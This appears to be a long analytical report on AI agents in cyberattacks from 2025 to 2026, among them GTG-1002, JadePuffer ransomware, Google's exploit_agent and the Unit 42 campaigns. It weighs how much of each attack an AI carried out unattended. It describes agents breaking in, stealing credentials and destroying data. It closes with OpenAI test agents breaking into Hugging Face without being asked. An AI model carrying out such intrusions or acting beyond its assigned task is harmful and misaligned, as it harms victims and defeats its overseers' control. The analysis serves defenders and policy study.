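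The times Anthropic reports are hard to reconcile with careful checking, because nobody can validate several hours' worth of stolen data in 5 to 20 minutes. The operators may have checked only the main findings, or the teams that took over later may have checked the rest. Checking may explain part of the gap between the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people and the roughly 3 to 5% of working time in its two examples. Without an error rate, we can't tell how much of the operators' work was deciding what to do and how much was correcting Claude's mistakes.

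Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think that the problem of invented findings is "rapidly fading". They cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2025, programs that pay for reports of security flaws received large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. In 2026, curl was still getting many AI-written reports, but more of them described real flaws than before AI. This is only indirect evidence about intrusions, because the people who submit such reports may have learned to check them first. It also concerns software flaws, which are easier to confirm than the value of a stolen document. But it suggests that the errors of September 2025 are a poor guide to how much checking a similar group would need now.

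### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic contrasts the espionage campaign with a case it published three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A single criminal, whom it tracks as GTG-2002, had used Claude Code against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, demanding from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

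In November, Anthropic wrote that people in this earlier case had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Parts of its August report support this, describing Claude's role during the break-ins as real-time assistance, including guidance on gaining higher permissions and moving through the network. But the report also says that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Klein told The Verge at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

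"End-to-end" probably meant that Claude contributed at every stage while the criminal kept choosing what it should do next, which would make the two descriptions compatible. Most of the technical work in the extortion case would then fall in the second of the four degrees of AI involvement, execution under step-by-step direction, and the espionage campaign in the third. But Anthropic published no count of human decisions for the extortion case, so the contrast depends on the company's own description, which became more modest once it had the more striking espionage case for comparison.

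In some respects the extortionist, GTG-2002, delegated more than the spies of GTG-1002, who named their targets in advance. GTG-2002 was opportunistic and had Claude scan thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones, so the scan results helped determine who became a victim. The criminal did give Claude written guidance on preferred methods and how to prioritize targets, which is what Cornish called a standing decision.

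Claude also studied the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, drafted the ransom notes, and suggested other ways to make money from the data. The espionage campaign had no equivalent, because espionage doesn't require setting a ransom. The August report doesn't establish whether the criminal ever overruled Claude's figures.

Claude ran for longer without direction in the espionage campaign, but it had more influence over victims and money in the extortion case. Ranking the two by "autonomy" requires deciding which of these matters more. For a hospital assessing its own risk, how an attacker chooses victims is arguably more important than how often the attacker gives Claude instructions.

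### Doubts about the evidence

Nearly everything publicly known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which named none of the victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that defenders use to check whether an intruder has been in their network. He also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing security tools could detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it has information-sharing agreements. That partly answers the complaint about indicators, but it doesn't help outsiders check Anthropic's account.

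Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. She also asked how often people had to intervene and how reliable Claude's output was. A month later, Graham gave more detail in his testimony about the approvals and errors, but not the numbers needed to answer her questions.

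Experts disagree less about what was new in the campaign than the argument at the time suggested. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic considers the campaign new because an AI linked the stages together. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agrees in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, where he calls the attacks themselves "trivial" and the largely self-driven orchestration the frightening part.

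Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, was more skeptical. She told Live Science that the campaign looked like a mix of AI and human direction, and that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's autonomy.

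Mitrokotsa's point about scripts is convincing for some phases but weak for others. Scripts have long been able to scan networks and test passwords. It is much harder to write one that can open an unfamiliar company's database, work out what the records are, and judge which would interest an intelligence service. Claude's work in the fifth phase is therefore the best evidence that the campaign did something new. But false findings would also be hardest to notice in that phase, and Anthropic hasn't said how good Claude's judgments were.

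Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have built its own system, and that using a closely monitored American model made detection likely. She suggested that the group may have wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. That fits poorly with Graham's testimony, which described a well-resourced effort to avoid detection. Graham thought the group probably chose Claude for its advanced abilities in programming and acting as an agent.

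American politicians described the campaign inconsistently too. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls it "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous". Three weeks later, Josh Brecheen, chair of one of the subcommittees that held the hearing, said that such attacks could now proceed with "little to no human interaction". The committee's earlier wording is closer to Anthropic's published account.

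### The same method a year later

Anthropic's later cases make it less likely that GTG-1002 was a one-off. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the campaign's method has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common the method is among attackers in general.

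People in these operations still chose the targets and reviewed the data to be taken. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention people approving the steps in between, exploiting a flaw or using stolen passwords. The attackers may have stopped requiring those approvals, or Anthropic may have left them out for brevity. In one Russian espionage operation, agents automatically rebuilt malware that security products had started to recognize, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

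## The JadePuffer ransomware case of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported that an AI agent had broken into an organization's systems, encrypted or deleted its data, and left a ransom note. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and called the case the first documented example of "agentic ransomware". In an interview five days later, the report's author said that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers. A ransomware gang makes money only if the victim decides to pay, and in this case it is doubtful that anyone could have collected the ransom.

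### How people commit ransomware crimes

*Your files have been encrypted* (Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2023) presents a crime script for the whole ransomware process, including the people involved. Most earlier research had covered the technical side or single stages. The script is based on 44 court documents from Dutch- and English-speaking countries and interviews with 10 experts.

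In their account, groups invest time, effort and money in malicious software and infrastructure long before the break-in. They also outsource parts of the process. They get into victims' systems through security weaknesses. After the attack they have to deal with the victim, and some groups offer customer service. They launder the money through cryptocurrency exchanges or through mixers, which pool many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from.

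Customer service makes more sense if one thinks of the gang as selling the victim a key to the encrypted files. According to *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung devised a sound way to do this around 1996. Victims of earlier ransomware could often recover the key by taking the program apart, but in Young and Yung's design they can get it only by dealing with the criminals.

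These cases predate today's AI agents, and an agent might not need all the helpers a human gang needs. But anyone who wants a ransom still has to find a victim, break into their systems, make a credible demand and receive the money.

### What Sysdig reported

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on two machines. The agent first broke into an internet-facing server that ran a tool for building AI applications and had a known, unpatched flaw. It searched this server for passwords, cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services, then explored the internal network and set the server to contact the attacker regularly.

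From there it attacked its real target, a separate database server that was also exposed to the internet. It took over the service that stored configuration settings and spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database into the underlying machine. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. None of the individual techniques was new.

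Sysdig collected its evidence at the first machine, where it could read the programs that the agent sent to the second. Clark mentions text "planted" on the target and a "jail" that captured stolen files, so the first machine was probably a decoy for observing attackers, although he doesn't say so. If so, the break-in is weak evidence that the agent could enter a network defended against intruders. The second server apparently belonged to a real victim, which Sysdig hasn't named.

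### The evidence that an AI was in charge

The agent's programs were full of plain-language comments, for instance about which databases were likely to give the best return and which was the largest. People rarely annotate commands they will use only once, but language models do it by default. The comments are therefore convincing evidence that a model wrote the programs, but not that it decided what to do, because it would have written the same comments if a person had directed every step.

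The speed of the agent's corrections is better evidence of autonomy. In Clark's main example, the agent created an administrator account but could not log in to it. Twelve seconds after the failed login, it tested two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it deleted the account and created a new one in a different way. The new login worked 11 seconds later. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the 15-line correction. The agent made similar corrections elsewhere, such as working out why an attempt to delete a database had failed.

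Nobody was directing the agent step by step during such sequences. But the episode with the account took less than a minute, so it doesn't show whether a person approved the larger steps. Before it began encrypting, the agent wrote a marker recording that it had finished the previous task, which Clark interprets as "signaling readiness to proceed". The signal may have been meant for another program or for a person, and Clark doesn't say how long the agent then waited. The agent either ran unattended or worked between approvals, which are two of the four degrees of AI involvement, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

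Clark also reports that the agent responded to the planted text in a way that made sense only if the agent had understood the text. He doesn't describe the text or the response, so outsiders can't judge this claim. He says the behavior recurred in sessions weeks apart, so someone or something started the agent more than once. His last argument, based on the payment address in the ransom note, is weak because he can't tell whether the model invented the address.

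The agent ran more than 600 separate programs in what Clark describes as a short period. His combined evidence leaves little doubt that an AI did the technical work.

Sysdig has a commercial interest in the case. It sells software that detects attacks on cloud systems as they happen, and its report recommends that kind of detection and advertises one of its products. Being first to document a new type of attack also brings publicity. But Clark published several facts that weaken his own headline claim, including the problems with the ransom and his inability to see the agent's instructions.

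In ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, made a stronger claim, saying that the time between the first warning sign and serious damage is now "measured in seconds, not hours". That may be true of the time between a failed step and the next attempt, but in this attack the search for a way out of the database alone took eight minutes, and it came before the encryption.

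### The clarification of July 6

Early coverage accepted Sysdig's description. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reported that there had been "no human at the keyboard", but also noted that Sysdig couldn't explain where the login details for the database server had come from.

In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026), Clark said that a person had "set up and pointed the operation", provided its servers and chosen the victim. CyberScoop added that the agent hadn't taken the login details from the victim's environment, which indicated that a person had obtained them through an earlier compromise. HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, an extract from a TechCrunch story, also reports that someone obtained the login details separately and supplied them to the operation.

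The part about the login details is an inference. On July 1, Clark had written that their origin was unknown, and Sysdig hasn't published any new evidence since. The operator could have bought them, or another AI agent could have stolen them in an earlier attack. Clark also hasn't explained how he knows that a person chose the victim. He may have reasoned that if the agent had the login details for one particular server, someone had sent it there, which is plausible.

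The agent got into the second machine, its main target, with login details that it had apparently been given. It had collected many passwords on the first machine, but Sysdig didn't see it use any of them to get into the second. Clark's report says that the agent "harvested and reused credentials", but the passwords it describes the agent trying on other internal services are factory defaults. The case shows that the agent could use a working password for its main target, but not that it could get one itself.

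TechCrunch's story says that the clarification doesn't contradict Sysdig's original claim. This is right in a narrow sense, since Clark never wrote that the agent had chosen its victim, and he called the database server the "intended target", which implies that somebody had intended it. But he also called the attack "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". A reader who knew how people commit ransomware crimes would have assumed that this included the preparation.

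The name JadePuffer added to the confusion because Sysdig gave it to the operator but also used it for the agent in its report, and news stories did the same. In Scholes (2026), *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel warns that people may forget the operator and imagine that such attacks choose their own targets.

Nobody outside the operation knows which model the agent used. CyberScoop reported that Sysdig had found evidence of several models in the keys the agent had gathered for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Clark later told TechCrunch that these keys were among the stolen data and didn't show which model was making the decisions, according to Syzov's *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the story. A Microsoft researcher named McDonald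 suspected an open-weight model without safety training, since in his experience the leading companies' safeguards work well. Sysdig neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

### Who did what

Placed along the course of a ransomware crime, the published facts look like this:

| Part of the crime | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools and servers | Someone set up the agent, a control server and a server for stolen data | A person |
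| Choosing the victim | Someone pointed the agent at its target | A person, according to Clark |
| Breaking into the first machine | The agent used a known flaw | The agent, though who picked this machine is unknown |
| Getting login details for the target | They came from outside the observed attack | Probably a person |
| Taking control of the target | The agent took over the configuration service | The agent |
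| Encrypting and deleting data | The agent encrypted settings and deleted databases | The agent, possibly after an approval |
| Demanding payment | The agent wrote and left a note | The agent, though the source of the payment address is unknown |
| Negotiating with the victim | Sysdig reported no contact | Unknown |
| Restoring the data | Apparently impossible | Nobody |
| Collecting and laundering the money | Sysdig reported no payment | Unknown |
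| Avoiding arrest | Sysdig found no link to any known group | Unknown |

The agent's known work all falls in the middle stages of the attack. Sysdig was watching a machine that the attacker passed through, so it would not have seen a negotiation or a payment. The lack of evidence about the later stages therefore doesn't show that people carried them out, or that nobody did.

The rows at the top affect how far such attacks can spread. McDonald warned that extortion campaigns now depend mostly on the attacker's budget, so thousands or tens of thousands could run at once. According to the TechCrunch story, that is hard to reconcile with Clark's clarification. If a person has to choose each victim, provide the servers and find login details, human work still limits the number of attacks. How much it limits them depends on facts that Sysdig doesn't have. An operator with a purchased list of 1,000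 working passwords would need little time per victim, while one who had to break in separately each time would need a lot.

Clark concludes that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent", and that an attacker who runs the agent on stolen access to an AI service pays almost nothing. The second claim is hypothetical, since Sysdig doesn't know how this operator got access to a model. The first claim fits the middle of the table well, but the case is better evidence that an attacker without much skill can use an agent to destroy a database than that such an attacker can use one to earn a ransom.

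### The lost key and the doubtful address

The agent generated a random encryption key and displayed it once. According to Clark, it never saved the key or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. However, the key may have remained in the agent's records, which Clark couldn't see, because the agent worked by reading the output of its own programs.

Even with the key, the victim would have recovered only the configuration settings, because the agent had deleted whole databases. In a comment in its code, the agent claimed that it had already backed up the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. The first version of the ransom note described customer data as encrypted, but the program that left the note had encrypted only the settings.

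The payment address was at least as serious a problem. It appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a language model would have seen it many times in training. It is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and its owner immediately moves every deposit elsewhere. Clark says he can't tell whether the model reproduced the address from memory, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator supplied it and may control the wallet. The first explanation seems much more likely, because the second requires the operator to own one of the best-known example addresses in Bitcoin.

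Losing the key would not by itself have stopped the operator from getting paid, because a victim who didn't know it was gone might have paid anyway. A wrong payment address is harder to get around, but the note also gave an email address. If someone was reading the mail, they could have sent the victim a different payment address. Sysdig found no trace of the email address in other cases and doesn't know whether anyone used it.

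Victims do consider whether they will get their data back. *Slachtofferschap van ransomware in Nederland*, a summary of research on Dutch victims by the same researchers as the crime script, lists trust that payment will restore access as one of the main reasons for paying, and lack of that trust as one of the main reasons for refusing. It reports that only 4.1% of one group of victims and 7.6% of another paid.

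*Falling victim to ransomware*, from The Hague University of Applied Sciences, reports an experiment by the same team, which asked 445 owners and managers of small and medium-sized Dutch businesses how they would respond to a hypothetical attack. Most were unlikely to pay, and whether they could afford the ransom seemed to make no difference. They were more likely to pay if they had no backup or if a security company advised them to. A JadePuffer victim without backups would have been under pressure to pay, but a competent adviser who had seen the agent's code would have told them that paying was pointless.

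Experts disagree about why the key was lost. Walton thinks the operator was an amateur who launched the agent without making sure that it kept the key or had the right address. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) summarizes a report by the security company NCC Group, which considers it unclear whether the loss was accidental or intentional. NCC Group also says the attack may have been a proof of concept that was never meant to make money.

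Human gangs may normally avoid this kind of failure because they divide the work. Gangs that get their ransomware from a supplier presumably also get a tested way of keeping keys, because a supplier that takes a share of each ransom wants the victims to pay. JadePuffer's agent wrote the encryption program itself during the attack, without a supplier or anyone else to check whether the ransom would work.

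### A complete intrusion and a complete offense

An intrusion is complete when the attacker has got through all the technical stages, from entry to theft or damage, and JadePuffer's attack was complete in this sense. In a crime script, an offense is complete when the offender has got what they committed it for, so if the operator wanted money, the offense was probably incomplete. The attack was still criminal, since breaking into a server and destroying its data are crimes whether or not anyone pays.

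MITRE ATT&CK's technique *Data Encrypted for Impact* covers both encrypting data to sell the victim a key and making data permanently inaccessible because nobody saved or sent the key. The two look nearly the same to a defender watching the network, but a criminologist would class them as different crimes, extortion and sabotage. If JadePuffer's operator wanted only to destroy data or to test the agent, the attack succeeded, the ransom note was incidental, and the ransomware script is the wrong standard for judging the attack.

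Whether an AI carried out an attack "end-to-end" depends on which stages are counted. As far as Sysdig could see, Clark's claim holds from the first break-in to the ransom note. It doesn't hold for the full span from choosing a victim to spending the money, because a person did the earliest parts and the last ones may never have happened. Later claims of a first fully automated attack also need to be checked for which stages they cover.

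The distinction matters less to the victim, who loses the data either way. In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies, recovery made up about four fifths of the average victim's loss and the ransom one fifth. An agent that can destroy data is therefore dangerous even if it can't collect a ransom. But criminals tend to repeat attacks that make money, so the number of attacks to expect depends heavily on whether agents can also collect. The JadePuffer case is too little evidence to tell, since it was one attack with no known payment, in a month when NCC Group counted 894 listings of ransomware victims.

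The original description remained in some places after the correction. The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that doesn't represent the organization's official views, records that the agent encrypted or deleted the data "without human intervention". That is defensible as a description of the encryption, but the entry's title calls the whole case the "First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack". By late August, the notes for the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an interview with Clark and a colleague, described the case as "one of the first" documented and mentioned direction by a threat actor.

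### The return later in July

According to NCC Group, the agent returned to the same compromised environment after 17 days. It brought a program called ENCFORGE. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes ENCFORGE as built to destroy the files that make up AI models, and NCC Group says it also targeted training data.

This moved the choice of what data to attack to an earlier point in the crime. In the first attack, the agent looked at the victim's databases and decided which were worth deleting. In the second, whoever designed ENCFORGE had already decided what kind of files to attack, another standing decision. The agent still had to get the program running, and when its first attempt failed, it changed its approach, rewrote its scripts several times and succeeded. NCC Group describes the agent as returning for the second attack, but that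 doesn't establish whether a person sent it.

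## Unattended attack systems reported in late 2026

On November 16, 2026, Google described an AI system that turned newly published software fixes into attacks and launched them without waiting for a person. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quotes a company statement that this era "has arrived". In the JadePuffer case, which Sysdig had also called a first, a person had directed the agent to its target, but the system Google found could start a new attack whenever a software company released an update.

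Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the system as part of a broader move from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. The published evidence supports only the claim that software could find and use a way into a website without a person operating it. People still built the system, gave it access to AI models, and very likely limited its targets. Google's account does not establish who profited.

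### The exposed server

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a chain of AI agents that Google's researchers call exploit_agent. The researchers found it on an internet-exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data. The agents continuously compare the code of widely used software before and after its makers publish fixes. When a fix appears, the agents infer which flaw it repairs, write an exploit and run it. They use both leading commercial models and locally hosted models.

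Skilled attackers have long studied fixes to learn about the flaws they repair, because anyone who hasn't installed a fix remains vulnerable. Automating this work gives defenders less time to install fixes, even if the attack itself is unremarkable. The automated work includes the demanding weaponization stage, although working from a published fix is usually easier than finding an unknown flaw.

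The server also held data stolen from victims and separate scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing backdoors on websites. One script removed backdoors that rival attackers had left. Neither Otto nor Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, says whether exploit_agent or a person ran these scripts.

Otto writes that Google's analysts believe the attack was the first run end to end by AI, with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". But the sentence he quotes from Google covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which ends when the attacker gets in. Markovic likewise reports that at least one operation no longer needs a person to turn a new fix into a working attack. Exploring the network and stealing the data come afterward, so neither statement shows that AI carried out a whole attack.

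Google could read the software and configuration files, so it has good evidence of what the system was designed to do. The evidence of what the system achieved is weaker, because the stolen data could have come from guessed passwords or flaws that someone exploited by hand. Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked, and none of the three articles follows a single intrusion from beginning to end. A comment in a configuration file also calls the system a "pilot", so its operator may have considered it a trial.

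Google inferred the operator's language from Russian comments in the code but did not name a group or a state. Comments are easy to fake, and an AI may have written these. Even AI-written comments would be some evidence of a Russian-speaking user, though, because programming assistants usually answer in the user's language.

### An unattended run and an operation without people

An unattended run is only one part of an operation. The run lasts from the moment the system starts on a target until it succeeds or gives up. The operation also includes building the system, deciding what it may attack, paying for it and doing something with the results. Google's claim concerns the run. A crime script covers the operation, and there the evidence on exploit_agent is patchy:

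| Part of the crime | What Google found | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | A working framework labeled as a pilot | One or more people, perhaps with AI help |
| Getting access to AI models | A file telling the user where to enter access keys | Apparently a person |
| Setting the scope | Signs of interest in French media, entertainment and education sites | Probably a person |
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | Agents designed to do both | The system |
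| Breaking in | Agents designed to launch the exploits | The system |
| Exploring networks and keeping access | Separate scripts | Unknown |
| Stealing data | Victims' data on the server | Unknown |
| Using or selling the data | Nothing reported | Unknown |

The interest in French websites is the best clue to who set the scope. A system that attacked every site running a vulnerable program would presumably have found victims in many countries and industries. So someone may have given it a list of sites or a rule for choosing them, which would be a standing decision in Cornish's terms. The clue isn't conclusive, because the operator may have picked the French sites for the other tools on the same server.

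Someone also had to supply access to the models. Access keys link requests to an account whose owner normally gets the bill, but that owner may not be the attacker. According to Matthews, Google found criminals stealing and reselling access to paid AI services, and others running AI systems on companies' cloud accounts. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million in total. The trade news site SecurityBrief describes an intruder who switched on AI services in a victim's cloud account and asked for a larger allowance of graphics hardware. Nothing published links exploit_agent's keys to this trade. Even if its keys were stolen, the operator had to acquire them, and their rightful owner or the AI company could have canceled them.

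SecurityBrief reports that Google used this kind of leverage to disrupt several of the campaigns it described in September, disabling accounts and other assets. Canceling keys works even when nobody is approving the attack's individual steps, but it might only have slowed exploit_agent down, because that system was also connected to local models.

An unattended system can be dangerous even when people do some of the work, because that work may not grow with the number of victims. Suppose building such a system takes 100 hours. That is 10 hours of human work per victim if it attacks 10 sites, but only 6 minutes if it attacks 1,000. If a person also spends 10 minutes sorting each victim's data, the total for 1,000 victims is 16 minutes each, and more victims can't bring it below 10. The human tasks that limit such an operation are therefore the ones that have to be repeated for every victim.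 These usually include negotiating a ransom, but not a one-time choice of country. We don't know whether exploit_agent still needed people for any task that had to be repeated for every victim.

### The credential theft Google reported in September

Google had published a similar case two months earlier without calling it fully autonomous. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) attributes it to a financially motivated attacker using a framework of several agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the attacker used agents to compromise a cloud resource and then to plan, build and carry out the theft, all within six hours.

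According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, the attacker built the framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. Playbooks prepared in advance directed the scanning and the collection of login details. The framework solved technical problems and switched network addresses without an operator.

Much of the September operation could therefore have continued without further input from the attacker. But Google said at the time that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* describes the agents as coordinating parts of an attack "under human direction". That direction may have consisted mainly of the prompt and the playbooks.

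If so, the two cases differ less than the change in Google's language suggests. People prepared both systems, but the September agents worked from playbooks, while exploit_agent had to work out a new attack from each fix. A person also started the September theft for a particular purpose, whereas a software company's announcement could set off exploit_agent. exploit_agent was new in that it both wrote exploits and used them with no person in between. Google had reported in May that criminals had already used AI to build a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

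The six-hour limit also left little time for human attention to each theft. If a single attacker worked the whole time and stole only 2,000 sets of login details, they would have had less than 11 seconds for each. The six hours don't include preparing the playbooks or whatever the attacker did with the login details afterward, though stolen passwords earn money only when someone uses or sells them.

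### People and agents in Palo Alto Networks' cases

Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, has published more detail about what people did during attacks. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42, the company's threat research group, tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system with standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 10 of these campaigns between July and September 2026, against targets including government, logistics and education.

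In every campaign, the attackers planted a backdoor through a vulnerable web application and then handed the work to an agent. A person set the objective, provided the initial access and made the strategic choices, such as telling the agent to target a payment system. The agent explored the network, collected login details, gained higher permissions and moved between machines, then reported back.

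In the Unit 42 campaigns, people handled the break-in and agents did most of the rest. Google found almost the reverse with exploit_agent, where agents handled the break-in, though it is unclear who did the work that followed. The two sets of evidence come from different operations, so together they don't show one complete unattended attack.

Dekel and Fakterman also used the time between commands to tell when an agent took over from a person. The median gap was 23.9 seconds while the person was working and 1.4 seconds afterward. As in the GTG-1002 campaign, a person could not have directed each step at that speed but could still have given occasional approvals.

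Pauses in an agent's activity may be better evidence of human approval than its bursts of commands. One campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. At 1.4 seconds each, 8,000 commands take just over three hours, so the agent was probably idle for most of the 12 days. In another campaign, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days. The agents may have been waiting for instructions during the gaps, or the operators may have been asleep or busy with other victims. Checking whether the agents changed what they were doing after the pauses would help distinguish these explanations.

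The agents chose how to pursue their objectives. One tried five different ways to gain higher permissions after earlier attempts failed. Another moved from one server to a second with a different operating system, started installing backdoors there within two minutes, and over the next 26 minutes put them in more than 40 places.

At an American hospitality and gaming company, an agent came across the names of cloud storage areas and immediately targeted payment and financial data. It may have decided that this data was the most valuable, or it may have been told to look for it. A log of its commands would look the same in both cases. Only the agent's instructions could show which happened, and those are often held by the attacker.

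A second Unit 42 report, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), describes attackers using an open-source agent framework called Cairn to breach targets "autonomously". EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), which covers the same report, calls the campaign AI-assisted and says that human operators ran 25 operations in August and September. Both descriptions can be right, because a person can start 25 operations and leave each one to an agent.

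The operations targeted at least 19 organizations, and Unit 42 found unauthorized access or retrieved data at 10. The success rate per organization is about half at most, since there may have been more than 19 targets. The rate per operation is unknown because Unit 42 could not link every operation to a particular organization. Google has not given even a rough success rate for exploit_agent.

The same company investigated an extortion case that went as far as ransom negotiations. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the attacker used agents to do in less than 10 hours what Palo Alto Networks estimated would normally take people about two weeks. During the negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used leading AI models and frameworks designed for attacks. That claim deserves little weight by itself, because extortionists have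 a reason to sound formidable. Unit 42 also found several agents working in parallel and structured files that carried information between sessions, which is better evidence of AI use. eSecurity Planet doesn't mention AI taking part in the negotiations.

### Conspicuous traces and broken exploits

Attackers who gain this speed are currently easier to notice. Google concludes that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", since they leave recognizable traces in network traffic and code. Faisal reports that in all the campaigns Unit 42 examined, the agents organized their commands under headings and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts also contained notes explaining what the agent was doing and why.

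These traces help a defender recognize that an agent is at work, but they don't identify the attacker. An agent writes new code for each victim, so investigators no longer have the reused tools that Hutchins and colleagues relied on to link one attack to another.

These traces may also be less common among agents than they appear, because investigators are more likely to attribute an attack to an agent if it contains an agent's typical headings and comments. An agent that left none could be mistaken for a person or an ordinary script, and its attack would then be missing from the sample.

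How much an attacker minds being noticed depends on the crime. Someone who tries to break into hundreds of websites can still succeed after losing most of them, while a spy usually needs to keep access. Even so, Markovic reports that suspected Chinese espionage groups are experimenting with these frameworks. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier and more independent of people as the models improve.

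Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used to run websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. exploit_agent was designed to study fixes like these, but its failure rate may be quite different, because an agent that runs its exploit against a real site can usually tell whether it worked and try again, while someone who posts an exploit online may never have tested it. Defenders have to sort the broken exploits from the few that might work.

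Google also reported that attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This increase is worrying, but it is not evidence about systems like exploit_agent, which start from a published fix and so target flaws the software's maker already knows about.

### How far others can check the evidence

Outsiders have to rely on Google for most of what they know about exploit_agent. The companies that issued the access keys are best placed to check this information, because they could match the keys to accounts and read the requests the agents sent to their models. Those requests would also show whether a person was sending instructions between the attacks. Any records of requests to the local models would be on the operator's machines.

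Palo Alto Networks' evidence is easier to test indirectly. Faisal names none of the victims, so nobody else can re-examine those intrusions. But any company that investigates break-ins can check whether the time between commands in its own cases also drops sharply, from about 24 seconds to less than two. People can also run Cairn and the other open-source frameworks in a laboratory to learn what they can do without human help, though such tests can't show how much help a particular attacker gave them.

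Both companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. The web page for Dekel and Fakterman's report lists 15 related Palo Alto Networks products and services, and Google mentioned its own security tools in its announcement. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at words such as "autonomous", but less of a reason to doubt that the attacks happened. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, described the attacks in fairly restrained terms, telling reporters that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

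The reports have some corroboration. Google reported attacks with Cairn against an American aerospace organization, and Unit 42 reported attacks with it against targets that included semiconductor companies and defense policy groups. They may have seen parts of the same campaign. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using another open framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. The warning independently supports the view that such tools are spreading, but it concerns a different system from exploit_agent.

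## The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Whoever built exploit_agent wanted to attack websites, but OpenAI had only set its agents a hacking test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

### The test and the break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether an AI model can find and exploit software flaws. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run in AISI's Zero Energy range, played a smaller part. Many copies of both models were involved, though news reports often describe a single agent.

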